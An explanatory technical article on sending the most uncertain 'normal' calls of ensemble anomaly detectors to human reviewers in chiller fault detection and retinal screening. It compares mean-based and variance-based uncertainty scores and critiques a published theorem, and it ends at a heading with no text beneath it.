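# Sending uncertain negative predictions to human review in fault detection and medical screening

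## Why early faults and early disease are classified as normal

An anomaly detector is a program that sorts cases into normal and anomalous, using data that may come from sensors in a building's cooling plant or photographs of the retina in a screening programme. When a detector does the first sorting, people usually look only at the cases it calls anomalous. This works well enough for severe faults and advanced disease, which a good detector seldom misses, but badly for incipient anomalies. These are faults or diseases at an early, mild stage, when the data still look much like those of a healthy machine or eye. As a partial remedy, Baihong Jin, Yingshui Tan and colleagues, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, measured how uncertain each "normal" call was in work from 2019 and 2020, and proposed that a person check the most uncertain ones.

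Suppose an engineer monitors a chiller, the machine that cools water for a large building's air conditioning. In normal operation, 270 gallons of water a minute flow through its condenser, the part where the machine gives off heat. The engineer trains a neural network on recordings of normal operation and of a severe fault that cut the flow by 40 per cent, to 162 gallons. Later, a mild fault cuts the flow by 10 per cent, to 243 gallons. That is 27 gallons from normal and 81 from the only fault in the training data, so the network will very likely classify the chiller as healthy. *A Novel Semi-Supervised Data-Driven Method for Chiller Fault Diagnosis with Unlabeled Data* (2020) gives 10 and 40 per cent as the mildest and most severe levels of this fault in a widely used set of chiller experiments.

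The same problem arises in a detector that reads many sensors at once. Jin, Li and colleagues (2019) illustrated it in two dimensions in *Detecting and Diagnosing Incipient Building Faults Using Uncertainty Information*. They put healthy points inside a circle of radius 0.3 and severe faults outside a circle of radius 0.7, and trained a network on those two groups alone. Any boundary within the empty ring separates the training data perfectly, so the data do not favour a tight boundary, which would catch most mild faults, over a loose one. Given points from the ring, the network classified those nearer the centre as healthy and most of the others as faulty. Its outputs were ambiguous only for the few points right on the boundary. Almost everywhere else they were very close to 0 or 1, so the output for a fault wrongly classified as healthy looked just like the output for a healthy point.

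Ordinary classification or regression can recognise mild cases if it is trained on labelled data from every stage, but such data are scarce. Jin and Li's group thought it infeasible to collect every fault type at every severity for a machine as complex as a chiller. Another option is to train on normal data only and flag whatever departs from them. An autoencoder, for instance, is a network that learns to reconstruct normal data and raises an alarm when its reconstruction is poor. Jin, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ensemble Classifiers Powerful Enough*, point out that a single model of this kind can still classify an unfamiliar mild fault as normal.

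### The severity scale

Both of the examples that run through this literature have a scale of five severity levels, from SL0 (normal) to SL4 (most severe).

The chiller data come from RP-1043, a project of ASHRAE, the American heating and cooling engineering society. The experimenters ran a 90-ton centrifugal chiller under 27 operating conditions and introduced each fault at four severity levels, SL1 to SL4. They plugged condenser tubes to imitate fouling, added nitrogen to imitate gas that will not condense, reduced the water flows, and ran the chiller with too little or too much refrigerant. *Incipient Anomaly Detection with Ensemble Learning* (Jin, 2020), a Berkeley dissertation, uses six of the eight faults because an earlier study found limitations in the data for the other two. SL1 and SL2 count as incipient, and SL3 and SL4 as severe.

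A level on this scale is a percentage change in one physical quantity, as *Time Series Analysis in Compressor-Based Machines* (2024) explains, and the quantity differs from fault to fault. SL1 is therefore the smallest step the experimenters took with a given fault. It is no fixed distance from normal. When Jin and Li's group plotted the data, reduced water flow and non-condensable gas lay further from the normal cluster than refrigerant leaks, overcharge and fouling did, which makes the weak condenser flow of the opening case one of the easier faults. Other detectors find other faults hard. *Choosing an energy-efficient software architecture for building system diagnostic support* (2026) lists the results of a model-based detector on five RP-1043 faults over the four levels: it caught all the non-condensable gas, 69 per cent of the fouling, 62 per cent of the leaks, 51 per cent of the reduced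 evaporator flow and only 20 per cent of the excess oil. (Excess oil is one of the two faults that Jin left out.)

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes and a leading cause of blindness among working-age people in rich countries. Clinicians grade it as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. The main image collection, Kaggle-DR, holds 88,702 photographs. About 74 per cent show no retinopathy, 7 per cent show mild disease and 15 per cent show moderate disease. Severe and proliferative disease each account for a little over 2 per cent.

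The cutoff between negative and positive differs between the two scales. For chillers, every fault from SL1 upwards is positive. For retinas, a case is positive only if the patient needs a referral, which starts at SL2. Mild retinopathy (SL1) therefore counts as negative even though it is an early stage of the disease, and a reviewer who finds it in an image predicted negative has not found a missed case. The shares above also imply that moderate disease (SL2), the level just above the cutoff, makes up about three quarters of the cases a retinal detector should refer.

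### Two error rates and one threshold

A detector computes an anomaly score *s*(*x*) for each case *x*, and a higher score means that an anomaly is more likely. The detection threshold τ turns the score into a call: positive if *s*(*x*) > τ, negative otherwise. Two rates describe the mistakes:

- false-negative rate = P(called normal | the case is anomalous)
- false-positive rate = P(called anomalous | the case is normal)

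The false-negative rate is the share of all anomalous cases that are classified as normal. It does not directly measure the share of "normal" calls that are wrong. Publications do not always make clear which denominator they use. For the chiller detector with the 20 per cent result, *Choosing an energy-efficient software architecture for building system diagnostic support* leaves the false-positive rate blank because the denominator of the original paper's "false alarm rate" is unclear.

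The counts below are invented to show how the two rates change. They cover 100 anomalous cases, many of them mild, and 1,000 normal ones.

| Threshold τ | Anomalies called normal | False-negative rate | Normal cases called anomalous | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 45 | 45% | 5 | 0.5% |
| 0.20 | 30 | 30% | 20 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 12 | 12% | 100 | 10% |

Lowering τ can only move cases from the negative side to the positive side. Each anomaly that moves is one fewer miss, and each normal case that moves is one more false alarm, so the miss rate can only fall and the false alarm rate can only rise. Lowering τ from 0.50 to 0.20 finds 15 more anomalies but adds 15 false alarms. Lowering it further to 0.05 finds another 18 but adds 80 false alarms. The trade-off worsens like this when the remaining anomalies lie among the normal data. No threshold can separate the two groups, so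 only a better score can improve both rates at once.

Where should τ go? A value of 0.5 is the natural default for scores between 0 and 1, and does little harm if most cases score near one end. It gives no control over false alarms, though. Jin, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Using Ensemble Classifiers to Detect Incipient Anomalies*, instead fix the false-positive rate at a chosen level *q* on the development data, the data on which they build and tune the detector. With *N* normal cases in those data, they pick τ so that

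(1/*N*) · Σ 1{*s*(*x*ᵢ) > τ} = *q*,

where the sum runs over the normal cases and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it does not. In practice this means sorting the scores of the normal cases and reading off a value. With 10,000 normal cases and *q* = 1 per cent, τ goes just below the hundredth-highest score. Radar engineers use the same idea under the name of constant false alarm rate detection. (One could also derive τ from the costs of the two errors, if one knew them.)

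This calculation uses only normal data, which are plentiful. It therefore sets the false-alarm rate but not the miss rate, which depends on how the mild cases score. A detector with *q* = 1 per cent may miss 5 per cent of incipient anomalies or 60 per cent, and the threshold setting does not show which. Even the 1 per cent holds only for normal data like those in the development set. A healthy chiller under an unfamiliar load can score higher than any healthy chiller in that set.

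### Sending some of the negatives to a person

*Exploiting Uncertainties from Ensemble Learners to Improve Decision-Making in Healthcare AI* (Tan, Jin and colleagues, 2020) keeps the existing threshold and changes what happens after the detector classifies a case. The detector is an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models, or of several random passes of one model, on the same case.

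1. The ensemble screens every case and calls it positive or negative.
2. Every positive goes to a human diagnostician, who confirms it or disagrees.
3. Each negative gets an uncertainty score, which a formula computes from the outputs of the ensemble's members, and the scheme ranks the negatives by that score.
4. A fixed share at the top of the ranking, the uncertain negatives, goes to a diagnostician as well. The rest, the certain negatives, keep their "normal" label and nobody looks at them.
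5. Where the model and the first diagnostician disagree, a second diagnostician decides.

The share in step 4 depends on how many cases people have time to read. (The two groups of authors write it differently: it is *q* per cent in Tan and colleagues, while Jin and colleagues call it θ and keep *q* for the false-positive rate.)

Tan and colleagues compare this with a baseline in which only the positives go to a person. A diagnostician reviews each false positive, so the harm is limited to some reading time and perhaps some worry. But because no one reviews the negatives, the whole system misses at least as many anomalies as the model does on its own, however good the diagnosticians are.

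In the middle row of the table, where τ is 0.20, the detector calls 90 cases positive, 70 of them correctly, and 1,010 negative, including the 30 missed anomalies. Under the baseline, people review only the 90 positives, so they never see those 30. If they also review 5 per cent of the negatives, about 50 cases, a random selection would contain one or two of the missed anomalies, since only 3 per cent of the negatives are wrong. The uncertainty score has to select more of them than that. If it ranks 15 of the 30 among the top 50, the extra review halves the misses and increases the number of cases people read by about half.

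Results on real images are similar, though weaker. Tan and colleagues tested their ensembles on 30,577 retinal photographs, with a nominal review share of 5 per cent and a score based on the ensemble's average output. The best ensemble flagged about 2,285 negatives, of which about 820 were actually referable. About 1,918 missed cases remained, 29 per cent fewer than under the baseline. The ensemble was trained with only a fifth of the available SL1 and SL2 images, and no diagnosticians reviewed the flagged photographs. The count assumes that reviewers correctly label every missed anomaly they receive, an assumption that Jin and colleagues, who count in the same way, state explicitly.

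Lowering τ would also send more cases to a person. Ranking negatives by uncertainty adds very little beyond that if the uncertainty score measures only how close a negative came to the threshold, because the scheme then amounts to a second, lower threshold for referral. But the uncertainty ranking can differ from a ranking by anomaly score. The members of an ensemble have slightly different decision boundaries, and a case on which they disagree can be suspicious even when their average score looks normal.

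Measuring disagreement helps more with some early anomalies than with others. Jin and colleagues expect the most disagreement at SL2, where the members' boundaries run through the data. SL1 cases can lie so close to the normal ones that every member classifies them as normal, leaving no disagreement to measure. The researchers therefore first make the members more sensitive by moving the boundaries towards the normal data, while holding the false-positive rate at *q*, and then rank the negatives, so their method still depends a good deal on the threshold whose mistakes it is meant to repair.

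The idea of a classifier that may decline to decide is much older, and C. K. Chow's 1970 analysis is the classic treatment. Chow's classifier rejects a case when even the most probable class is not probable enough, and passes it on for some other handling. The more cases it rejects, the fewer errors it makes on the rest. It treats doubtful positives and doubtful negatives alike. In the scheme of Tan and colleagues, every positive already goes to a person, so all the extra review can go to finding anomalies that the detector called normal.

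## How an ensemble yields a mean-based and a variance-based score

An ensemble of *K* detectors gives *K* outputs for each case, and their average is the ensemble's anomaly score. The uncertainty score is computed from the same outputs, using either their average or their spread. The spread is informative only if the detectors differ, since five copies of one network would all give the same output. In the empty-ring example, the networks in a useful ensemble would place the boundary at different radii and so could give different outputs for a mild fault inside the ring.

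### Ways of making the members differ

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, trains each ensemble member on its own sample of *N* cases, drawn at random with replacement from the *N* training cases. A given case appears in a sample with probability 1 − (1 − 1/*N*)^*N*, so for large *N* each member trains on about 63 per cent of the distinct cases. Members then disagree where the answer depends on which cases were in their samples. Bagging requires *K* training runs, which take little compute for decision trees. Jin and colleagues bagged both the trees and the neural networks in their chiller ensembles.

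For neural networks, the harm from losing 37 per cent of the cases can outweigh the benefit of added diversity. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, found that bagging made their results worse, so they trained every member on all the data. The members of such a deep ensemble share one architecture and differ only in their random initial weights and the random order in which they process the training examples. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) also warns that a bagged deep ensemble may do worse than one network trained on all the data. This matters for incipient anomalies, because if the development data contain only a handful of mild cases, each bagged member loses about a third of them.

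Lakshminarayanan's group recommends five members as a default. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, one network misclassified 22.2 per cent of the images, five averaged networks 19.1 per cent and ten 18.7 per cent, so the second five added little accuracy. (A variance estimate also becomes steadier with more members, which is a separate reason to want them.)

A different random start can be enough to make the networks in an ensemble disagree. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared the predictions of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Networks from different starts reached similar accuracy but disagreed on many images. Snapshots from a single training run, and random variations around its final weights, gave much more similar predictions. The disagreement in a deep ensemble therefore reflects differences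 between solutions that the training data do not rule out. The experiments used everyday photographs, so they do not show how much networks would disagree on a mild fault or an early lesion.

Training ensemble members from different random initializations does not guarantee a useful spread. Highly correlated members have a narrow spread even when their shared prediction is wrong, according to *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that replace engineering simulations.

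Tan and colleagues could not use a deep ensemble on retinal images because they were unable to train their networks from random starting weights and reused weights from a network trained on ImageNet. They built what they call a stacking ensemble, whose members can differ in almost any way. Their members differed in architecture (ResNet-34 or VGG16), subset of the images, resolution, how the training images were altered, and length of training. Disagreement between members reflects all these choices at once, so the spread cannot be used to tell which choice caused it.

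Training an ensemble adds little computation, since developers already train many candidate models while tuning and can keep several instead of one. But the operator still has to store *K* models and run all of them on every case. Running them in parallel saves time but not computation. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) names batch, masked and packed ensembles as designs that use fewer resources and give comparable uncertainty estimates.

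Monte Carlo dropout gets its ensemble members from one trained network. During training, dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero at each step to keep the network from fitting the training data too closely. Developers normally turn it off after training. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) left it on, sent each case through the network *T* times with a different random set of units at zero, and treated the *T* outputs as an ensemble. The method works on any network already trained with dropout and needs no extra training, but it does need *T* passes per case, which can run in parallel. Their formula for the predictive variance adds a constant to the sample variance of the *T* outputs, which does not change the ranking of cases.

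Dropout produces versions of one solution, each with some units missing. Fort's group found that these versions stayed close to the original network's predictions and never reached those of a network trained from a different starting point. In the ring, dropout would therefore give many slightly altered copies of one boundary and few different boundaries. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, also found gaps in dropout's uncertainty estimates.

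Test-time augmentation runs the same network on several altered versions of one image. *Trustworthy clinical AI solutions* (2022) lists flips, rotations, contrast changes and added noise among the alterations. The method again requires one training run and several passes per case. The spread reflects how much the output depends on how the image was taken. *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation* (2018) accordingly treats it as a measure of uncertainty from image noise and the position of the object. The network applies the same decision boundary to every version, so if that boundary is too loose, it may well call all versions of a mild case normal. The spread must also depend on which alterations the developer picks, and *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) lists the effect of different kinds of augmentation as a major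 open question.

### The four formulas

Write ŷₖ for the output of member *k*, a number between 0 and 1, and ȳ for the average of the *K* outputs. Jin, Tan and their colleagues consider four uncertainty scores:

- MEAN = 1 − |ȳ − τ|
- ENTROPY = −[ȳ log ȳ + (1 − ȳ) log(1 − ȳ)]
- VAR = (1/(*K* − 1)) · Σ (ŷₖ − ȳ)²
- KL = (1/*K*) · Σ [ŷₖ log(ŷₖ/ȳ) + (1 − ŷₖ) log((1 − ŷₖ)/(1 − ȳ))]

The sums are over the ensemble members, and logarithms are natural. MEAN and ENTROPY use only the average of the members' outputs, while VAR and KL also use the individual outputs.

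MEAN reaches its maximum of 1 when the average output ȳ equals the threshold τ. For a negative call, ȳ is at most τ, so the formula reduces to 1 − τ + ȳ, which grows with the average output. Ranking the negatives by MEAN is therefore the same as ranking them by the ensemble's own anomaly score, and a cutoff on MEAN acts as the second, lower threshold described earlier. Any gain over a single detector must come from the better anomaly score that averaging produces.

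ENTROPY measures how far the average is from certainty. It is 0 when ȳ is 0 or 1, peaks at ȳ = 0.5, and is symmetric around that peak. With τ = 0.5, MEAN is also symmetric around a peak at 0.5, so the two scores rank all cases identically, as Jin and colleagues point out. Among negatives alone, the rankings match for any τ of 0.5 or less, because every negative then has an average of at most 0.5 and both scores rise with the average across the negatives. The rankings of negatives differ only when τ is above 0.5. With τ = 0.7, a case at 0.65 has a higher MEAN than a case at 0.50 (0.95 against 0.80) but a lower ENTROPY (0.647 against 0.693). ENTROPY is useful mainly when nobody has set a threshold yet.

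VAR is the ordinary sample variance. The square is essential, because plain deviations from an average always add up to zero.

KL is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between each member's prediction and the ensemble's average prediction. This divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Lakshminarayanan's group used the sum of the same divergences to find the images on which their networks disagreed most. KL also equals the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions, which other authors call mutual information.

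KL and VAR are close relatives, and both are zero when all members agree. Smith and Gal showed that the variance is the leading term when one expands mutual information as a series, and offered this as the reason why the simpler score works. Their series expands the logarithm around 1, however, so it is poor for outputs near 0, where a detector puts many of its negatives. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) expands the entropy around the ensemble's average instead. For two classes this gives approximately

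KL ≈ *v* / (2ȳ(1 − ȳ)),

where *v* is the variance with *K* in place of *K* − 1. The same spread thus counts about five times as much around an average of 0.05 as around 0.45. KL moves a case with a very low average and a little disagreement up the ranking, and VAR does not. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists this dependence on location among the faults of mutual information and uses variance for that reason. For finding missed anomalies it is less clearly a fault, since one dissenting member among very low outputs might be just what a reviewer should look at.

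### Five members and three cases

Suppose an ensemble has five members and τ = 0.5. In case A, all five members output 0.45. In case B, four output 0.05 and one outputs 0.95. In case C, all five output 0.02. The averages are 0.45, 0.23 and 0.02, all below τ, so the ensemble calls all three cases negative.

| Case | Outputs | Average | MEAN | ENTROPY | VAR | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | five at 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.688 | 0 | 0 |
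| B | four at 0.05, one at 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.539 | 0.162 | 0.341 |
| C | five at 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.098 | 0 | 0 |

For case B, the four low outputs each lie 0.18 below the average and the high one lies 0.72 above it. The squared deviations add up to 4 × 0.0324 + 0.5184 = 0.648, and dividing by 4 gives a variance of 0.162.

If a reviewer has time for one case, MEAN selects A and VAR selects B. Case A would have been positive at a slightly lower threshold, but its VAR is zero, the same as that of case C, which looks entirely normal. Tan and colleagues make the same objection to VAR and KL, noting that an ensemble whose members all give 0.5 is as uncertain as possible but scores zero on both. MEAN doesn't capture disagreement between members. An ensemble with all five outputs at 0.23 would get the same 0.73 as case B, although in B one member puts the probability of an anomaly near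 1. Case C comes last or joint last on every score, so if it is actually an early fault, none of the four scores will help find it.

One identity connects the two kinds of score. Suppose that someone picks a member at random and takes its output as the probability that the case is anomalous. The variance of the yes-or-no label then splits into two parts:

ȳ(1 − ȳ) = (1/*K*) · Σ ŷₖ(1 − ŷₖ) + (1/*K*) · Σ (ŷₖ − ȳ)².

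*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) takes the left side as the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, which comes from ambiguity in the data, as with a coin toss. The last term is the epistemic part, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. In case A the total is 0.248, all of it aleatoric. In case B it is 0.177, of which 0.130 is epistemic. *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) explains that models trained on more data agree more, so adding data should shrink the epistemic part but not the aleatoric part.

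The last term is VAR times (*K* − 1)/*K*, so VAR ranks cases by the epistemic part alone. The total on the left rises with ȳ up to 0.5, so if τ is at most 0.5, it ranks the negatives in the same order as MEAN. The labels can mislead, because members that all lack the same knowledge can also agree on 0.45, and the formula then counts their shared ignorance as ambiguity in the data.

The identity also limits how much the two rankings can differ. VAR can never exceed ȳ(1 − ȳ) · *K*/(*K* − 1), which is only about 0.025 for five members with an average of 0.02. A negative can therefore have a large variance only if its average is somewhat raised, so many of the cases that VAR selects will also rank high on MEAN. In the experiments of both Berkeley papers, MEAN found more of the missed anomalies than VAR did.

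MEAN and VAR can order the negatives differently only if the members give graded outputs, which is called soft voting. In hard voting, each member outputs only 0 or 1. With each member's threshold at 0.5, case A becomes five zeros, the same as case C, and case B becomes four zeros and a one. Since ŷₖ(1 − ŷₖ) is zero for every vote, the aleatoric term is zero. VAR then depends only on the average and orders the negatives as MEAN does.

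### Putting the members on one scale

All of this assumes outputs between 0 and 1. Detectors that learn only from normal data, such as autoencoders, usually output a reconstruction error instead. This error has no upper limit and its typical size differs between models, so a plain average gives the most weight to the model with the largest errors.

Suppose two autoencoders monitor one chiller. On normal data, the first has an average error of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.005, and the second has an average error of 5 with a standard deviation of 1. A mild fault raises the first error to 0.06, eight standard deviations above normal, and leaves the second at 5. The average of the two errors rises from 2.51 to 2.53, a change much smaller than the second model's normal variation. The variance between the errors falls from 12.4 to 12.2, because it mostly measures the difference in scale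 between the models, and the fault brings the two errors slightly closer.

The usual remedy is to subtract each model's average error on normal development data and divide by its standard deviation. The two scores for the fault become 8 and 0. Their average is 4, compared with 0 for a typical normal case, and their variance rises from 0 to 32. The developer must then set τ again on the new scale. Another option is to replace each error with the share of normal development cases that have a smaller error. This keeps every score between 0 and 1, as ENTROPY and KL require, but every error above the largest normal one becomes 1, however large it is.

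Classifiers avoid the problem of scale, but their outputs may still be badly calibrated, meaning they do not match the actual frequency of anomalies. Jin and colleagues assume that this has little effect. In his dissertation, Jin justifies leaving out temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a classifier's log-odds by a constant. With two classes, the correction never changes the order in which one model ranks its cases, so it changes no decisions at a fixed false-positive rate.

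This holds for one model but not for an average of several. MEAN ranks case B, with its average of 0.23, above a case where all five outputs are 0.20. Dividing every member's log-odds by 2 changes B's outputs of 0.05 and 0.95 to about 0.19 and 0.81, which raises its average to 0.31. The outputs of 0.20 become 0.33, so the other case now ranks higher. The same correction cuts B's variance from 0.162 to 0.079. Calibration can therefore change which negatives reach a person, even when the correction is the same for every member. It also affects comparisons between methods. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), deep ensembles consistently outperform approximate Bayesian methods such as dropout, but their apparent advantage narrows once the individual members are properly calibrated.

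## Whether the mean or the variance ranks missed anomalies better

A reviewer with limited time should get the negatives most likely to be missed anomalies. Jin et al. and Tan et al. argue that MEAN ranks these higher than VAR does. Both papers support this with the same theorem and with experiments in which MEAN found more of the missed cases. Although the theorem's proof compares two quantities measured on different scales, its conclusion still holds within the paper's model of how ensemble members behave. But that model is narrow and leaves out the cases in which VAR could be useful.

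### The theorem and its proof

The researchers model each member's output on a given case as a random draw from a Beta distribution, which covers the interval from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, set its shape, and its mean is μ = α/(α + β). The researchers assume that α + β has the same value *c* for every case, so the distribution for a case depends only on α, which they take as the case's severity. With *c* = 10, a case with α = 1 has an expected output of 0.1, and a case with α = 2 has one of 0.2.

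The five-step proof compares two negative predictions, a milder case *i* and a worse case *j*, with αᵢ < αⱼ ≤ βⱼ. The condition αⱼ ≤ βⱼ keeps the expected output of *j* at or below 0.5. A good score *s* ranks *j* above *i*. Δ is the expected score of *j* minus that of *i*.

1. If Δ is positive, the score can rank the pair wrongly only when the observed difference between the two scores falls at least Δ below its expected value. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often any random quantity strays far from its mean, puts the probability of this at no more than the variance of the difference divided by Δ².
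2. If the two scores are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances.
3. The variance of a Beta distribution is σ² = μ(1 − μ)/(1 + *c*). This rises with μ up to 0.5, so the worse case has both the higher expected output and the higher variance. Δ is therefore positive for both scores.
4. For MEAN, Δ = μⱼ − μᵢ. For VAR, Δ = (μⱼ − μᵢ)(1 − μᵢ − μⱼ)/(1 + *c*), which is always smaller.
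5. The sampling variance of both scores shrinks in proportion to 1/*K* as the ensemble grows. Up to a constant factor, the bound on the probability of a wrong ranking is therefore 1/(*K*Δ²) for each score.

Since MEAN has the larger Δ, the researchers conclude that it has the lower bound and is likely to be the more robust score. (Readers who check the original should use the supplement of Tan and colleagues, which corrects three inequality signs in the submitted version.)

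A corollary shows that MEAN and VAR rank the negatives identically in an infinitely large ensemble, as long as μ is at most 0.5. In such an ensemble, the average output equals μ and the sample variance equals σ², and both rise with α over that range. Within the model, VAR's only weakness is therefore that a finite ensemble estimates it less reliably than MEAN.

### Comparing the gaps on a common scale

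The theorem's argument is weak where it moves from a larger Δ to a better ranking. Multiplying every VAR score by 100 leaves the ranking unchanged, but it makes the gap between any two cases 100 times as large, and that gap may well exceed the gap for MEAN. If it does, the theorem's reasoning would make VAR the better score, although the reviewer would still receive exactly the same cases.

How well a score ranks missed anomalies depends on the size of the gap relative to the random variation in the score. The constant factor in step 5 hides that variation, which is much smaller for VAR than for MEAN. A proper comparison divides each gap by the standard deviation of the difference between the two scores.

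With *c* = 10 and ten members, two cases with α = 1 and α = 2 have expected outputs of 0.1 and 0.2, and the variances of their outputs are 0.0082 and 0.0145. The expected gap in MEAN is 0.1. Averaging ten outputs divides the variance by ten, so the difference between the two averages has a standard deviation of √((0.0082 + 0.0145)/10) = 0.048, which makes the gap 2.1 standard deviations.

For VAR the gap is 0.0145 − 0.0082 = 0.0064 before rounding. The variance of a sample variance is

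(1/*K*) · [μ₄ − σ⁴(*K* − 3)/(*K* − 1)],

where μ₄ is the fourth central moment, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean. For these two Beta distributions the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.0095 for the difference, so the gap is 0.67 standard deviations. If the differences follow roughly a normal distribution, MEAN ranks the pair wrongly about 2 per cent of the time and VAR about 25 per cent of the time.

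The same calculation for other ensemble sizes shows how slowly VAR improves:

| Members | Gap in MEAN (standard deviations) | Pairs MEAN ranks wrongly | Gap in VAR (standard deviations) | Pairs VAR ranks wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.48 | 7% | 0.46 | 32% |
| 10 | 2.10 | 2% | 0.67 | 25% |
| 25 | 3.32 | 0.05% | 1.09 | 14% |

The percentages for VAR are rough because a sample variance from a few members has a skewed distribution. VAR would need about 90 members to separate these two cases as well as MEAN does with ten.

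VAR does even worse closer to the middle of the scale, because the variance of a Beta distribution barely changes as its mean approaches 0.5. With ten members and α = 4 against α = 5, MEAN ranks the pair wrongly about 7 per cent of the time and VAR about 47 per cent, which is close to chance.

So the researchers' conclusion survives in this model, though for a different reason from the one they give. It doesn't depend on the choice of *c* = 10 either. For two cases of nearly equal severity, the gap in standard deviations is always larger for MEAN, by a factor of at least 2(*c* + 1)/(*c* + 2). That is 1.83 when *c* is 10 and above 1 for any positive *c*. (The factor follows from a general inequality: the kurtosis of a distribution is at least one more than the square of its skewness.)

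Even on a common scale, the theorem's bounds could not have shown whether MEAN or VAR has the lower probability of error, because the method with the lower upper bound may still have the higher probability. In the example with ten members, Chebyshev's inequality limits MEAN's error to 23 per cent, although the actual figure is near 2 per cent. Its limit for VAR is 220 per cent, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100 per cent.

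### What the model leaves out

Severity in this model means α, not a clinical grade or a percentage of lost water flow, and α/*c* is the average output that an infinitely large ensemble would give. For a negative, MEAN is the average of the *K* actual outputs plus a constant. It therefore directly estimates the quantity that counts as the truth in this model, while VAR estimates it from the spread of the outputs, so MEAN's better ranking is unsurprising. If every member gives an early chiller fault an output of 0.02, that fault is very mild under this model and belongs at the bottom of the list.

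Fixing α + β at *c* also makes the variance μ(1 − μ)/(1 + *c*), which depends only on the mean μ. Two cases with the same mean therefore have the same variance, so VAR can't add anything to MEAN.

Case B from the earlier example had four outputs of 0.05 and one of 0.95, with an average of 0.23 and a VAR of 0.162. With *c* = 10, the model gives a case with an expected output of 0.23 a variance of only 0.016. Matching case B's variance would require a *c* of about 0.1. In case A, all five outputs were 0.45 and the variance was zero, which would require a very large *c*. No single *c* fits both cases, so the model cannot describe the pair on which MEAN and VAR disagreed.

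Jin and colleagues checked the Beta assumption by eye. For each type of model and each severity level, they picked nine cases at random, drew a histogram of the trained models' outputs on each case, and fitted a Beta curve to it. Beta curves can be flat, humped, lopsided or U-shaped, so it is easy to find one that fits the outputs on a single case. The check does not show whether α + β stays the same from case to case, which is the assumption that ties the variance to the mean.

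The corollary offers a better test, since the two scores should nearly agree in a large ensemble. Tan and colleagues ran dropout networks 50 times on each retinal image. In one setting, 259 of the 1,196 negatives flagged by MEAN were missed cases, compared with about 103 of the roughly 1,285 flagged by VAR. That is hard to reconcile with a constant α + β, at least for dropout. The failure of the assumption hurt VAR here. Many healthy eyes evidently had high variance and a low mean, and the researchers suspect that much of this variance came from the randomness of dropout itself.

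The proof also assumes that the scores of the two cases are independent, but in practice the same members score both. A network with a loose boundary tends to give low outputs to both a milder and a worse case, so the two averages rise and fall together. Their difference therefore varies less than the proof allows for, which helps MEAN rank the two cases correctly.

### Reviewing by MEAN is the same as lowering the threshold

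MEAN for a negative equals 1 − τ + ȳ, so a scheme that flags every negative whose MEAN exceeds a cutoff *u* flags those with ȳ > τ − (1 − *u*). With τ = 0.20 and *u* = 0.93, people review the negatives with an average above 0.13. They already review all the positives, whose averages lie above 0.20, so they review every case above 0.13. They would review the same cases if the developer set the threshold at 0.13 and flagged no negatives.

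The two arrangements therefore find the same anomalies with the same number of first readings, and differ only in how the detector labels the cases in between. That label can still change the number of second readings. In the scheme of Tan and colleagues, a second reader decides whenever the first disagrees with the model. Suppose, as in the invented example of the opening section, that 50 extra cases contain 15 missed anomalies and that the first reader judges all 50 correctly. The first reader then disagrees with the model on the 15 anomalies if it called the cases negative, but on the 35 healthy cases if a lower threshold made them positive. The lower threshold therefore gives the second reader 20 more cases to decide.

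The equivalence also fails if nobody reviews the positives. If a detector shuts down a chiller on every positive call, lowering its threshold would shut down more healthy chillers. Flagging the negatives just below τ would send those cases to an engineer instead.

In screening, where people review every positive, the equivalence means that a fair comparison must give each method the same number of readings. In both Berkeley papers, people read fewer cases under the baseline than under MEAN or VAR, so part of any improvement over the baseline comes from the extra reading. For MEAN, the entire improvement comes from it, because the same ensemble with a lower threshold and the same number of readings would have found exactly the same anomalies. The 29 per cent cut in missed retinal cases reported earlier therefore comes from reading about 2,285 more images in a sensible order, and is not evidence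 that an uncertainty score adds information to the anomaly score.

When reviewers see every positive, using MEAN to flag uncertain negatives has the same effect as lowering the threshold τ. The false-positive rate can hide this, because a healthy case counts as a false positive if it scores above τ, but not if the scheme flags it as an uncertain negative. Two systems that send reviewers the same images can therefore report different false-positive rates. Jin and colleagues list a lower τ and the use of MEAN among three complementary recommendations that can work better together. For a developer whose reviewers see every positive, applying both amounts to lowering the threshold twice.

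A fair test gives every method the same total number of human reviews, including both positives and flagged negatives. The baseline is then the ensemble average with a lower threshold. MEAN can only match this baseline, while VAR can do better or worse because it can flag a case with a lower average and more disagreement instead of one just below τ.

Even comparisons between MEAN and VAR need this correction, because Jin, Tan and their colleagues set each cutoff on the development data, and the two scores then flag different numbers of cases on new data. In the retinal experiment behind the 29 per cent figure, VAR flagged about 2,162 negatives, of which 670 were missed cases. Interpolating between MEAN's results at neighbouring review shares suggests that MEAN would still have done better, finding about 780 missed cases among the same number of flagged negatives.

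### Combining the two scores

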